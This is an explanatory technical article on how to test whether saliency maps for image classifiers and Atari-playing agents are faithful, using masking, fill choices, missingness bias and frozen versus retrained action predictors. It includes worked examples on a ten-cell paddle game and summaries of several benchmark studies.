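# Testing the faithfulness of saliency maps by masking inputs and predicting actions

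## Saliency maps, faithfulness and action prediction

A saliency map assigns a score to each part of an input, such as each pixel of an image, to indicate how much that part mattered to a decision. Researchers developed these maps for image classifiers, the networks that name the object in a photograph, and later applied them to programs that play video games. The map is usually displayed as a heat map over the image, with high-scoring regions in bright colours. The heat map alone does not show whether those regions produced the decision. A masking test tries to answer part of this question by hiding everything except the highest-scoring few per cent of the input and measuring how often a model can still predict the decision. Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, ran such a test on human and machine play in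 six Atari games, leaving as little as 2% of the input visible.

### States, policies and recorded play

In a simple video game, a ball bounces around the screen and the player slides a paddle along the bottom edge to meet it. At each moment the player observes a state and picks an action: left, right or stay. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions. A trained agent's policy is usually a neural network. Reinforcement learning trains the network by adjusting its weights over many games to favour choices that brought more reward.

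A single frame of this game shows the ball's position but not its direction, and the right move depends on whether the ball is rising or falling. Atari researchers therefore commonly stack the last four frames into one state. Krauss and Yairi shrink each colour frame from 210 by 160 pixels to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels, so a four-frame state holds 28,224 numbers.

Recorded play is a list of states, each paired with the action the player took in it. An action predictor is a network trained on such a list to take in a state and output the action the player most probably chose. Its accuracy is the share of states left out of training for which its top choice matches the recorded action. The method works the same way for any player. Krauss and Yairi used recordings of four people, made with an eye tracker running, and recordings of trained agents playing the same games.

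### How a map gets its scores

Gradient methods compute how much the network's output would change if one pixel changed by a tiny amount. Perturbation methods alter a patch of the image, run the network again and compare the outputs. Greydanus and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, used perturbation because gradient maps of Atari agents had generally been poor. They blurred the image around one point at a time and recorded how much the agent's output changed. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) notes that perturbation needs only the agent's inputs and outputs, so it works on any agent. The two methods can disagree about the same pixel. For example, if dimming a ball slightly doesn't change the network's output but removing the ball changes it a lot, the gradient at the ball is near zero even though blurring it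 out has a large effect.

An attention map comes from a part of the network that learns, during training, to put a weight on each region. The later layers receive the image or its encoded features multiplied by those weights, so the map is part of the network's computation, whereas gradient and perturbation maps are measured afterwards. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 15 works on saliency maps that use attention, 10 that use perturbation and 7 that use gradients. "Attention map" can also mean a model of where a person looks. Krauss and Yairi have one map of each kind. Their contextualized, task-relevant (CTR) map is a mask trained to preserve action prediction, and their temporally integrated overt attention (TIOA) map predicts where the player has looked over about the last three seconds.

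### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that evaluations of explanations often conflate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a person. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They wrote about language models, but the distinction also applies to games. A saliency map that highlights the ball and the paddle in every frame will convince anyone who knows the rules. If the network actually chooses its actions based on a flicker at the edge of the screen that correlates with the ball's position, the map is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful map would highlight the flicker, and most viewers would think the map was broken.

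Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings cannot test faithfulness, because a person able to judge whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also reject human-made answer keys, because an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes, and an answer key shows what the model should have done. They don't accept better performance by users as evidence either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Its users would do better because the odd highlights would alert them to wrong answers, but none of the highlights would be related to how the model worked.

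Research on game-playing agents has still relied heavily on visual inspection. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), studies typically compute saliency maps for a single agent on a few state-action pairs, then interpret the agent's strategy by looking at the maps. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, this procedure measures plausibility.

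A similar gap appears in robotics with written explanations. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, used 200 samples to compare two versions of a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it steers. Further training often brought the planned path closer to the expert's even where the written reasoning had stayed the same or got worse. Good driving was therefore weak evidence that the reasoning was connected to the steering.

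Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation approximates the model and loses information, so a determined critic will always find inputs where the two differ. They call for degrees of faithfulness, stated for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of the input. A masking test gives a graded score, but what that score measures depends on the test's design.

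### Sufficiency and necessity

A heat map marks some parts of the input as more important than others, and Jacovi and Goldberg describe two ways to test this. One is to erase the high-scoring parts and expect the decision to change, which tests whether those parts are necessary. The other is to erase the low-scoring parts and expect the decision to stay the same, which tests whether the remaining parts are sufficient. A set of features is sufficient if the action can be recovered from it alone, and necessary if removing it either changes the action or leaves too little to recover the action from.

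Suppose that in the paddle game the ball drops straight down and casts a shadow on the floor directly beneath it. The positions of the ball and the paddle are together sufficient to determine which way to move. The ball is not necessary, because the shadow shows the same column. The paddle is necessary but not sufficient, because its position doesn't show where the ball will land. Without the shadow, the ball would be necessary too. Whether an input is necessary therefore depends on what else is on the screen, and a game with many redundant cues may have several small sufficient sets with almost no pixels in common.

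Krauss and Yairi define decision-relevant features as those "sufficient for predicting the player's action". Their definition does not require the features to be necessary, and keeping a few features while hiding the rest does not test whether they are.

### The masking test in five steps

1. Rank the features of a state by their scores in the map.
2. Keep the top fraction. This fraction is the activation rate.
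3. Hide the rest by putting something else in its place, such as zeros or noise.
4. Have a model predict the action from what remains, and count how often it matches the recorded one.
5. Repeat at several fractions.

Testing a map at several fractions of the input matters because a single fraction can make the map look more faithful than it is. *Saliency-R1* (2026), which evaluates maps for a model that answers questions about images, reports results at 5%, 15% and 30% of pixels.

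A game with ten cells can show the whole procedure. The ball is in a top row of five cells, and the paddle is in a bottom row of five. The ball falls straight down, so one frame is enough, and there is no shadow. The policy moves the paddle towards the ball's column and keeps it still if it is already there. The 25 combinations of ball and paddle columns are assumed to be equally likely. The correct action is left in 10 of them, right in 10 and stay in 5.

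In one of these states the ball is in column 4 and the paddle in column 2, so the action is right. A map scores the ball's cell 0.9, the paddle's cell 0.8 and every other cell below 0.1. At an activation rate of 20% both objects stay visible and the action is certain. At 10% only the ball remains. The paddle could then be in any of five columns, three of which call for a move to the right, so the best guess is "right", with a 60% chance of being correct. Averaging over all 25 states, for a map that ranks the cells this way throughout and a predictor that always makes the best available guess, gives these accuracies:

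| Cells kept | What remains visible | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | nothing | 40% |
| 1 of 10 | ball | 64% |
| 2 of 10 | ball and paddle | 100% |
| 10 of 10 | everything | 100% |

Always answering "left" is correct in 10 of the 25 states, so accuracy starts at 40%, as the first row shows. Even a useless map can raise it. A map that marks the two left-hand corner cells in every state, regardless of where the ball and paddle are, allows 60% accuracy at an activation rate of 20%, because an object is sometimes in one of those corners and the predictor can use that information.

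Saliency maps in general are also limited because they give each cell a single score, which can't record a relation between cells. The ball alone raises accuracy by 24 points over guessing, and so does the paddle alone, but the two together raise it by 60. Jacovi and Goldberg note that treating a heat map as an explanation assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption they do not necessarily endorse. It fails even in this tiny game, where the ball's column means little except in relation to the paddle's.

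### Faithful to whom?

A map tested in this way might be faithful to the human player, to the trained agent, or to the action predictor used in the test. In the shadow example, a person might play by watching the ball, while a separately trained agent responds only to the shadow. If they make identical moves, their recordings are identical, and a predictor trained on either recording may rely on the ball, the shadow or some mixture. A map that marks the ball and the paddle will get a perfect score on the masking test whichever recording the tester uses. That map is faithful to the person but not to the agent, and its faithfulness to the predictor depends on what the predictor happened to learn in training.

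Jacovi and Goldberg found that some evaluations assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, an assumption that rules this case out. Without it, accuracy on masked states mainly reflects the predictor and the features it received. To test the agent itself, a tester can feed the masked states to the agent's own unchanged policy, which is a different experiment from training a new predictor on them. A human player has no network to query, so a tester needs evidence beyond the record of moves. Eye tracking supplies some, but it shows only where the eyes pointed. Krauss and Yairi stress that people also attend to things at the edge of vision or in memory, and that no true label for this internal attention exists.

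### Why there is no true map to compare with

The simplest way to check a saliency map would be to compare it with the correct one. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) explain in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* why this is seldom possible. In a short list of rules, the mechanism is known, but the rules are already the explanation, so a map adds nothing. In a deep network, every weight can be inspected, but the weights don't show which pixels were responsible for an action. "Responsible" is also ambiguous. If a network averages the positions of the ball and its shadow, the ball's score depends on whether one dims it slightly, deletes it or keeps only the ball.

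Researchers have relied on imperfect checks of faithfulness. For photographs, they can compare a saliency map with a box that a person drew around the object, but *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) observes that a faithful map will score badly if the classifier relies on the background. For Atari agents, Maier and colleagues cite a comparison with human gaze, which describes people rather than the network's computation. They also note that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps in only one case, an experiment in which they had planted the relevant feature themselves. This method is sound but covers only the planted feature. Maier and colleagues instead rebuilt an Atari console so that every operation is known and open to gradient methods. This gives a true account of how the joystick affects the screen, but it doesn't explain how the screen affects a player's joystick movements.

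### Fidelity in explainable reinforcement learning

Researchers have no true saliency map to compare against, so they test explanations by intervention and usually call the property they measure fidelity. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes the common procedure. The researcher removes the features that the explanation marks as critical and checks whether the agent's performance drops substantially, or removes the non-critical features and expects little change. With the number of removed features held fixed, a larger drop after removing critical features counts as higher fidelity. Removing the critical features gives evidence about whether they are necessary, while removing the rest gives evidence about whether the critical features are sufficient. Performance here can mean the agent's game score, which is different from the share of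 single actions that a model predicts correctly.

Saulières found that only 55 of 238 works on explaining such agents compared their method with another, and that the field has no unified way to do so. *XRL-Bench*, a benchmark by Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), is one attempt at a standard. It replaces features with zeros, feeds the result to the original policy and measures how often the action stays the same, averaged over many different numbers of masked features. In the game Breakout, the measure separated the five methods tested well. When the features ranked unimportant were masked, agreement ranged from 0.27 for the worst method to about 0.66 for the best. In Pong, which has six actions, all five methods fell between 0.148 and 0.169, roughly what picking an action at random would give. All five may have ranked the pixels badly, but it is at least as likely that a Pong screen full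 of zeros was unlike anything in the policy's training, so that its action would have changed however good the ranking was.

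## Building the masked input

A saliency map gives every feature of a state a score, but a masking test needs a yes or a no for each one. The usual rule keeps a fixed top fraction. If feature i has score sᵢ and the activation rate is r, its mask value mᵢ is

mᵢ = 1 if sᵢ ≥ τ, and mᵢ = 0 if sᵢ < τ,

where τ is the threshold that leaves a fraction r of the features at 1. In practice the tester multiplies r by the number of features, rounds to a whole number k, and sets τ to the k-th highest score. In the ten-cell game a rate of 20% gives k = 2, so τ is the paddle's score of 0.8, and only the ball and the paddle pass. Some methods score whole segments of an image at once. All the pixels in a segment then tie, and the tester has to break the ties, for instance at random.

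The rule uses only the order of the scores, so it treats a feature just inside the top k the same as one with a much higher score. It also keeps k features in every state, regardless of how many matter there.

A looser alternative is to control only the average activation over a dataset. Half the states might keep 2 features and the other half 16, for an average of 9. Krauss and Yairi use the top-fraction rule for their gaze-based TIOA maps and the average for their CTR maps. Across 1,024 sampled states, the activation of individual CTR maps was spread fairly evenly around the target, with a longer tail of high values for the agents' maps. In Freeway, where the player steers a chicken across a busy road, the human maps mostly mark the chicken while it waits, then the road ahead and the cars once it sets off. A mask with only its average fixed can keep fewer cells while the chicken waits and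 more while it crosses. A TIOA mask keeps the same fraction in every state, so the two kinds of mask match in their average rate but not state by state.

### What 2% means on a 21-by-21 grid

Krauss and Yairi mask an encoded version of the state instead of its pixels. For each game, they first train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a state and then reconstructs it, and use its compressing half as the encoder. The encoder turns the four stacked frames into a 21 by 21 grid of cells, with 32 numbers in each cell. The mask has one value per cell, which multiplies all 32 numbers. The grid's 441 cells hold 14,112 numbers in total, half as many as the original state.

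| Activation rate | Rate × 441 | Cells kept | Numbers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8.82 | 9 | 288 |
| 0.04 | 17.64 | 18 | 576 |
| 0.08 | 35.28 | 35 | 1,120 |
| 0.16 | 70.56 | 71 | 2,272 |
| 1.00 | 441 | 441 | 14,112 |

For the CTR maps these counts are averages, and they hold only if the mask values are all close to 0 or 1.

Each kept cell sits over a block of 4 by 4 pixels, since the frame is 84 pixels wide and the grid 21 cells wide, but its 32 numbers come from a larger area. The encoder has three convolutional stages, each of which combines neighbouring values, and it blurs slightly before each of two reductions in resolution. If every convolution and blur combined a 3-by-3 neighbourhood, a common size, one cell would depend on a square of 21 by 21 pixels, a sixteenth of the frame. Pixels near the edge of that square would usually have little influence, but nine well-separated cells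 could still together depend on more than half the screen.

A cell also summarises four frames. In Krauss and Yairi's example from Freeway, one feature can hold both a car's position and its direction of travel. A kept cell may therefore already contain the result of comparing several frames. High accuracy with nine cells would mean that nine local summaries were enough for the predictor, not that a person could choose the right move from 2% of the pixels.

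### How the CTR network learns its mask

The CTR network takes in a state and a number λ between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the grid the mask may keep. After an encoding stage like the autoencoder's, it combines information from increasingly distant parts of the grid, then adds summaries of the whole frame and the coordinates of each cell. It outputs a value between 0 and 1 for every cell. Each value can depend on other parts of the screen, including parts the mask then hides. The mask's shape alone can therefore carry information, which is a problem that has to be handled separately.

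Because no one can label the correct cells, Krauss and Yairi train the network jointly with an action predictor. The training loss, which both networks adjust their weights to reduce, is the sum of three terms: the predictor's error on the full features, its error on a masked version of them, and a penalty for keeping too much. Without the penalty, the masks drift toward keeping every feature, because more features never hurt the prediction.

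For one state, the penalty is the gap between the mask's mean value and λ, divided by λ. With λ at 0.05, a mask with a mean of 0.08 has a penalty of 0.03/0.05 = 0.6. With λ at 0.16, the same overshoot of 0.03 gives a penalty of only about 0.19, so the penalty is strictest for the sparsest masks. At the start of training, the penalty also applies to masks that keep too little, which Krauss and Yairi found made training more stable. They phase this part out over the first 100 epochs (passes through the data), leaving λ as a soft upper limit that a mask can exceed if the extra cells improve prediction by more than they increase the penalty.

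Each training batch uses six values of λ, so one network can produce masks at many sparsity levels. For the test, Krauss and Yairi adjust λ until the average activation over unseen states reaches the rate they want.

Instead of leaving the hidden cells empty during this training, they fill them with features from another state, picked at random. Write t for a feature of the state being explained, the target, and a for its mask value. Write u for the feature at the same place in the random state, and b for the mask value there. The predictor then receives

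a × t + √((1 − a)(1 − b)) × u.

Where a is 1, the masked input contains only the target's feature. Where a and b are both 0, the random state's feature replaces it. Where a is 0 and b is 1, the masked input is zero, which removes the random state's own important features so that the predictor's input doesn't contain two balls.

This blending penalizes intermediate mask values. If a is 0.5 and b is 0, the predictor receives 0.5 times the target's feature plus 0.71 times an unrelated one. The predictor does better when the mask values are 0 or 1. When Krauss and Yairi trained a network without blending, its mask values were less sharply divided between 0 and 1.

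### Why small weights matter

Multiplying a feature by 0.02 without adding anything in its place doesn't hide it, because the next layer can multiply by 50 and recover the original value. For example, a mask that gives 9 cells a value of 1 and the other 432 a value of 0.02 has a mean of (9 + 8.64)/441, or 4%, but a predictor trained with such masks could still use every cell on the grid. Setting a feature to zero does hide it, because no multiplication can recover the original value.

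To prevent this leakage when they later train agents on masked input, Krauss and Yairi set CTR values below 0.1 to zero and leave the rest unchanged. For the action-prediction test, they describe setting TIOA values to exactly 0 or 1, but for the CTR maps they describe only controlling the average. Blending has already pushed most CTR values towards 0 or 1, so the leak may be small. A stricter test would apply the top-fraction rule to both kinds of map, which would remove the small weights and fix the number of cells kept in each state.

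### How the TIOA map follows the eyes

The TIOA map starts from eye-tracking recordings. The players saw at most 20 frames a second, and Krauss and Yairi take the 60 most recent gaze positions, about three seconds of looking. They merge points within 6 pixels of each other, on the assumption that these belong to the same object. Each point then gets a weight that depends on its age. For a gaze point d seconds old, the weight is

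w = 1.1 − 10^(d/2.95 − 1).

A current gaze point has a weight of 1, one 1.5 seconds old has 0.78, one 2.5 seconds old has 0.40, and the oldest has 0.1. The weight falls slowly at first and then steeply because the curve is based on an earlier experiment, in which viewers found scrambled video much harder to understand once the sequences lasted longer than about 2.5 seconds.

Krauss and Yairi next blur the points with a spread of one degree of visual angle, roughly the area a person sees sharply. They shrink the blurred map to the 21-by-21 grid and scale it so that its 441 values sum to 1. A network with the same basic design as the CTR network learns to predict this map from the state alone. It can also make predictions for states without eye tracking, including those from an agent's games, but the predicted map shows where these players tended to look in similar states rather than where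 one player looked on one occasion.

The top-fraction rule turns the prediction into a mask. At a rate of 0.16, it always keeps 71 cells. If a player has been staring at one spot, most of those cells will have almost no predicted gaze, but if the player has been scanning the whole screen, the rule will discard places the player looked at.

### What to put in the gaps

An image network requires a value at every position, so hiding a feature means replacing its values with others. A good replacement removes the feature's information and leaves an input the model can still handle, but these aims conflict.

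- **Zero** is the simplest choice, but what it stands for depends on the input. In a greyscale image where 0 is black, it paints the region black. If the tester has rescaled the images so that their average is 0, it paints the region a medium grey. In an encoded grid like Krauss and Yairi's it may match nothing on the screen, because the encoder can produce non-zero numbers even for empty background.
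- **Black** acts as an eraser in many Atari games, whose backgrounds are black. A blacked-out ball looks like a screen with no ball. On a photograph, the same fill adds a dark rectangle.
- **The mean** of the dataset avoids extreme values but leaves a flat patch with visible edges.
- **Noise** destroys detail and adds a texture that the model may never have met. In a game of small bright objects, some of the specks may look like objects.
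- **Blur** keeps the image closer to normal, but it lets coarse information through.

A generative model can also paint plausible content into the gap. The danger is that plausible content for a paddle game includes a ball.

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that includes the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so a tester can also delete the tokens for the hidden patches without replacing them. This doesn't work with convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a complete grid.

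The choice of fill can change which explanation scores best, even for a linear model. Suppose a model computes 3x + y, with x = 1 and y = 5. Setting x to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting y to zero lowers it by 5, so y looks more important. Adding uniform noise between 0 and 1 to x raises the output by 1.5 on average, while adding it to y raises it by 0.5, so x looks more important. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this for linear models. Methods that account for the size of the input values score best when the fill is zero, and methods that use only the gradient score best when the fill is added uniform noise.

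For deep networks, Picard and colleagues used two common tests to measure how the choice of fill affects the ranking of explanation methods. Deletion starts from the full image and hides the highest-scoring pixels first. Insertion starts from an image that is all fill and reveals the highest-scoring pixels first. With a standard image classifier, more than 15 explanation methods and over 2,000 photographs, the deletion ranking changed markedly from one fill to another. The insertion ranking was much more stable, but Picard and colleagues don't find this reassuring, because about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything the classifier normally handles. They think a method scores well on insertion by getting past these unfamiliar images in the fewest steps.

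Keeping the top few per cent of the input and hiding the rest is equivalent to an early step of insertion. A masking test at a 2% activation rate therefore uses the inputs that least resemble the full images the model was trained on. Picard and colleagues also found that, with most fills, the classifier confidently predicted an object class for an image made entirely of fill. They propose computing a fill for each model, using an image that brings the model's last internal layer close to zero. This fill improves the trade-off between removing information and keeping the input similar to the training images, but does not eliminate it.

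### Missingness bias

Hidden regions can push a model towards particular answers, an effect called missingness bias. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of photographs and gave them to a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional classifier. It increasingly predicted "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton", which can look like a grid of black squares. This happened even when they hid the least important patches first. Once a quarter of the image was hidden, the wrong answers had little to do with what remained visible.

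Masking with the dataset's mean colour, one random colour per image or a random colour for each pixel gave results close to those for black. Blur reduced the bias, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what was in a fully blurred photograph, so it also removed less information. A vision transformer with the masked patches' tokens deleted mostly kept its original answer or moved to a related one. The same transformer did worse with blacked-out patches, but still much better than the ResNet.

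Missingness bias can make a good explanation look no better than a random one. Jain and colleagues compared four sets of importance scores by hiding the top-ranked patches and counting how many answers changed. One set came from the model under test, one from a copy trained with a different random start, one from a different architecture, and one from a random number generator. On the ResNet, all four sets changed the answers at about the same rate. On the transformer, the model's own scores changed the most answers and the random scores changed few. The four sets gave different results on the ResNet only after Jain and colleagues retrained it on images with half the patches missing.

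Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show the medical version of the problem. Their classifier found a tumour in a brain scan, then changed its answer to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant regions and left the tumour in view. Like Jain and colleagues before them, they measure the bias by comparing how often the model gives each answer on masked and on full inputs:

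bias = Σ p(answer | masked) × ln [ p(answer | masked) / p(answer | full) ].

The sum runs over all possible answers. In the ten-cell game, the full states call for left in 40% of cases, right in 40% and stay in 20%. A model that answered left 70% of the time, right 20% and stay 10% on masked states would have a bias of 0.18. A bias of zero means the overall frequencies match.

Matching frequencies are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that swapped left and right in every masked state would also score zero. The measure can also penalize a good predictor. With all ten cells hidden, the best possible predictor always answers "left", and the formula gives it a bias of 0.92. In a game where one action is very common, a good predictor should drift somewhat towards that action when it has little information.

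Sridhar and colleagues found that the bias depends strongly on the fraction hidden. For a model trained only on full inputs, a curve of accuracy against activation rate therefore reflects both the loss of information and the input's growing difference from the training data. They correct the bias by adding a small linear layer to the model's outputs, trained so that the corrected outputs on masked inputs match the original model's outputs on full ones. A separate layer for each fraction worked better than a single layer for all of them. On two tabular medical datasets, even a decision-tree model with built-in support for missing values was more biased when they left the masked values blank than when they filled in the mean.

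In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show how the masking method affects a comparison of saliency maps. They tested maps for a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They hid the highest-scoring patches first and measured the area under the model's confidence curve, where lower is better. With an extremely dark fill, a random ranking scored 0.355 and the real methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358. When they instead removed the patches without a fill, by blocking them from the transformer's attention, the random ranking scored 0.512 and the two best methods scored 0.336.

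Poolpol and colleagues' figures support the claim that the fill affects whether the test can distinguish a good map from a random one. This is narrower than their conclusion that rankings depend strongly on the fill. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout took the top two places under all four fills, with changes in their order smaller than the margins of error, and HiResCAM was always last of the real methods. The classifier was right on only 57% of the 116 test scans, but the pattern fits Xiong and colleagues' Pong result, where all five methods stayed near chance.

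### Five methods on four Atari games

The most detailed evidence on fills for game-playing agents is in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, by Huber, Limmer and André. They trained agents on Pac-Man (the MsPacman version), Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, and compared five ways of making a map:

- **Occlusion Sensitivity** slides a small patch of one colour over the state and records how the agent's output for the chosen action changes.
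- **Noise Sensitivity** is the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, which counts changes in the outputs for all actions.
- **RISE** hides random parts of the state many times over and gives high scores to pixels that tended to be visible when the output was high.
- **LIME** divides the state into segments, hides random combinations of them, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Huber and colleagues tried three ways of drawing the segments.
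- **SARFA** looks for changes that affect the chosen action in particular and leave the balance among the other actions alone.

Their first check was whether the maps depend on what the agent has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting from the output, and made new maps after each step for 1,000 states per game. A map that stays the same when the weights are random can't be explaining the trained policy. Most methods passed. Noise Sensitivity's maps changed little when the output layer became random, although that layer has the most direct effect on the choice of action. Replacing the method's blur with black made almost no difference, but scoring only the chosen action, as Occlusion Sensitivity does, largely fixed the problem. LIME's maps also stayed similar on one measure, which compares edges, but probably because the borders of its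 segments don't move when the weights change.

The second check, insertion, uncovers 84 pixels at a time (about 1.2% of the screen) and feeds each partly uncovered state to the unchanged agent. The score is the area under the curve of the agent's output, so a map scores well if its top pixels raise the output quickly.

These agents output a Q-value for each action, which estimates the future reward after taking it. A Q-value depends on both how good the situation is and how good the action is. If the three actions have Q-values of 50, 51 and 49, nearly all of each number comes from the situation. Huber and colleagues therefore used two scores. The state value was the Q-value of the chosen action, divided by its value on the full state. The action value was the advantage, which is the chosen action's Q-value minus the average over all actions, or 1 for the middle action here. The distinction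 shows in Pac-Man, where most methods often highlighted the on-screen points total, which reflects how the game is going but not which way to turn. None of the SARFA maps they inspected highlighted it.

They ran every test with a black fill and again with random noise, on 1,000 states per game, and included maps made of random scores for comparison. Each table cell gives the best method's score, followed by the random maps' score. Scores are comparable only within a cell.

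| Game | State value, black | Action value, black | State value, noise | Action value, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Occlusion 3.08; random 0.53 | SARFA 1.70; random 0.06 | RISE 1.10; random 0.85 | RISE −0.01; random −0.22 |
| Breakout | LIME 7.48; random 2.13 | LIME 0.71; random 0.07 | LIME −0.48; random −2.21 | RISE 0.85; random −0.76 |
| Frostbite | Occlusion 5.65; random 0.51 | SARFA 1.22; random 0.16 | RISE 0.92; random 0.88 | Noise Sensitivity 0.38; random 0.40 |
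| Space Invaders | LIME 1.11; random 0.56 | SARFA 0.59; random 0.13 | RISE −0.39; random −1.10 | LIME 0.87; random 0.89 |

The ranking of the methods changed with the fill. In Pac-Man, SARFA was the best method for action value with black and the worst with noise, where it scored −0.74, below the random maps. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps scored 0.02 higher than the best method on action value with noise. Given 1,000 states and the spread that Huber and colleagues report, the uncertainty in the random maps' average is about 0.04 in Frostbite and 0.13 in Space Invaders, so these results are better described as ties. Even a tie is a poor result for the methods, because Huber and colleagues had searched 4,918 combinations of settings for ones that did well on insertion under both fills, excluding any that needed more than three seconds per map.

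Much of the trouble came from making the maps with one fill and testing them with another. The search had selected black patches for both Occlusion Sensitivity and SARFA. Huber and colleagues then made new maps with grey patches for Occlusion Sensitivity and blur for SARFA. When tested on action value with noise as the fill, SARFA rose to 0.73 in Frostbite, clearly above the random maps. Grey Occlusion Sensitivity reached 1.04 in Space Invaders, but its lead was still too small to be sure of. These gains did not carry over to tests with the black fill. In Pac-Man, grey Occlusion Sensitivity fell from 3.08 to 0.32 on state value, below random, and blurred SARFA fell from 1.70 to 0.23 on action value.

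Breakout was a partial exception because LIME did well on most measures, but its scores also varied the most from state to state. No method did well on all four measures in every game. Huber and colleagues argue that researchers can use each map to answer a narrower question than "what mattered to the decision?", and that they should choose the question first and then a fill that suits it. For example, SARFA with black patches on Pac-Man can show which objects' presence affected the choice of action, because black erases objects from that screen.

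## Choosing the model that predicts the action

After masking a state, the tester needs a model to predict the action from what remains. This can be the original policy, unchanged, or a new model trained on masked states. The two options measure different things and can produce very different scores on the same masked inputs.

### Agreement and accuracy

Write sᵢ for state i, mᵢ for its mask and v for the replacement value. The masked state is

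s′ᵢ = mᵢ × sᵢ + (1 − mᵢ) × v,

with the multiplication done feature by feature. A frozen-policy test feeds the masked states to the original policy π and compares its choices with those it makes on the full states:

agreement = (1/n) Σ 1[ π(s′ᵢ) = π(sᵢ) ].

The sum runs over n states, and the bracket equals 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they don't. When none of the input is hidden, agreement is 100% for any policy that always picks the same action in the same state.

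For a retrained predictor, the tester masks a set of recorded states, trains a new network g on them, and scores it on masked states left out of training. The comparison is with the recorded action aᵢ:

accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[ g(s′ᵢ) = aᵢ ].

This score usually stays below 100% even when nothing is hidden, because people act differently in similar states and g is trained on limited data. A retrained predictor's accuracy at 2% activation should therefore be compared with its accuracy on full states.

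The frozen-policy test checks whether the policy still picks the same action, while the retrained predictor measures how much information about the action remains in the masked data, whether or not the original player used it.

The ten-cell game shows how the scores can differ. Suppose the policy subtracts the paddle's column from the ball's column, moves right if the result is positive and left if it is negative, and counts an empty row as column 0. With the paddle hidden, the result is always positive, so the policy always answers "right". That matches its choice on the full state in 10 of the 25 states, an agreement of 40%. A predictor trained on the same masked states reaches 64% because it can use information in them that this policy cannot, learning to answer "left" when the ball is far to the left.

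If an agent's recorded actions are its policy's own choices, the best possible predictor g scores at least as high as the frozen policy, because g could have learned the policy itself. In practice, g can score lower than the policy if it has too little data or is poorly trained.

The frozen-policy test can also score a map too highly. If a mask hides the paddle in exactly the states where the correct action is "right", this policy still chooses correctly in all of them. The map would then mark the paddle as unimportant, although the policy's choice on the full state depended on it.

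### Why human play needs a new predictor

A human player has no network to freeze, and Krauss and Yairi used existing recordings of amateur players from a dataset called Atari-HEAD. New volunteers could look at masked screens and choose moves, but they would soon adapt to the gaps, which would make them more like a retrained predictor than a frozen policy. Researchers could also train a network to imitate the person on full states and then freeze it, but that would test the network rather than the person.

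A further obstacle is that Krauss and Yairi's masks hide cells of an encoded grid that neither the people nor the agents received. To test the masks, they train action predictors on the masked states that the finished CTR and TIOA networks produce. They do this for the agents' games too, although a tester could have masked the agents' frames and queried the agents' policies on them. Using one procedure makes the human and agent scores easier to compare, but it leaves the agents' own policies untested. Krauss and Yairi acknowledge this limit, writing that high accuracy at a low activation rate means that the kept features are sufficient "for a predictor trained on that mask".

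### The case for retraining

The best-known argument for retraining comes from an experiment on photographs. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with the average colour. A ResNet-50 that scored 76.68% on clean pictures scored 0.5% on these. When they trained the same kind of network from scratch on the altered pictures, it scored 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the useful information, so the original network's low score was no evidence that the missing pixels mattered.

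Hooker and colleagues turned this into a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They compute a map for every training and test picture, replace the highest-ranked 10% to 90% of pixels with the average colour, train five new networks and measure their accuracy. If a map is good, accuracy should fall steeply. Three widely used methods did no better than random rankings, and usually worse. They were the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the picture) and guided backpropagation (which discards negative signals on the way back through the network).

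SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random rankings. Both combine the gradients from many noisy copies of a picture. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients. Plain SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients without squaring them, did not beat random rankings.

Retraining requires a lot of computation. The study tested 18 rankings on three datasets at five fractions, both removing and keeping pixels, so it needed 540 altered datasets and, with five networks trained on each, 2,700 training runs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, still count retraining among the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for the difference between masked inputs and the original training data.

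Retraining also discards evidence about the original model, as an artificial example from Hooker and colleagues shows. They made data with 16 features, only four of which contained the signal, and removed the other 12 first. A frozen linear model lost accuracy quickly, while a retrained one lost none until all 12 were gone. They conclude that the frozen test wrongly gives a good score to the worst possible ranking.

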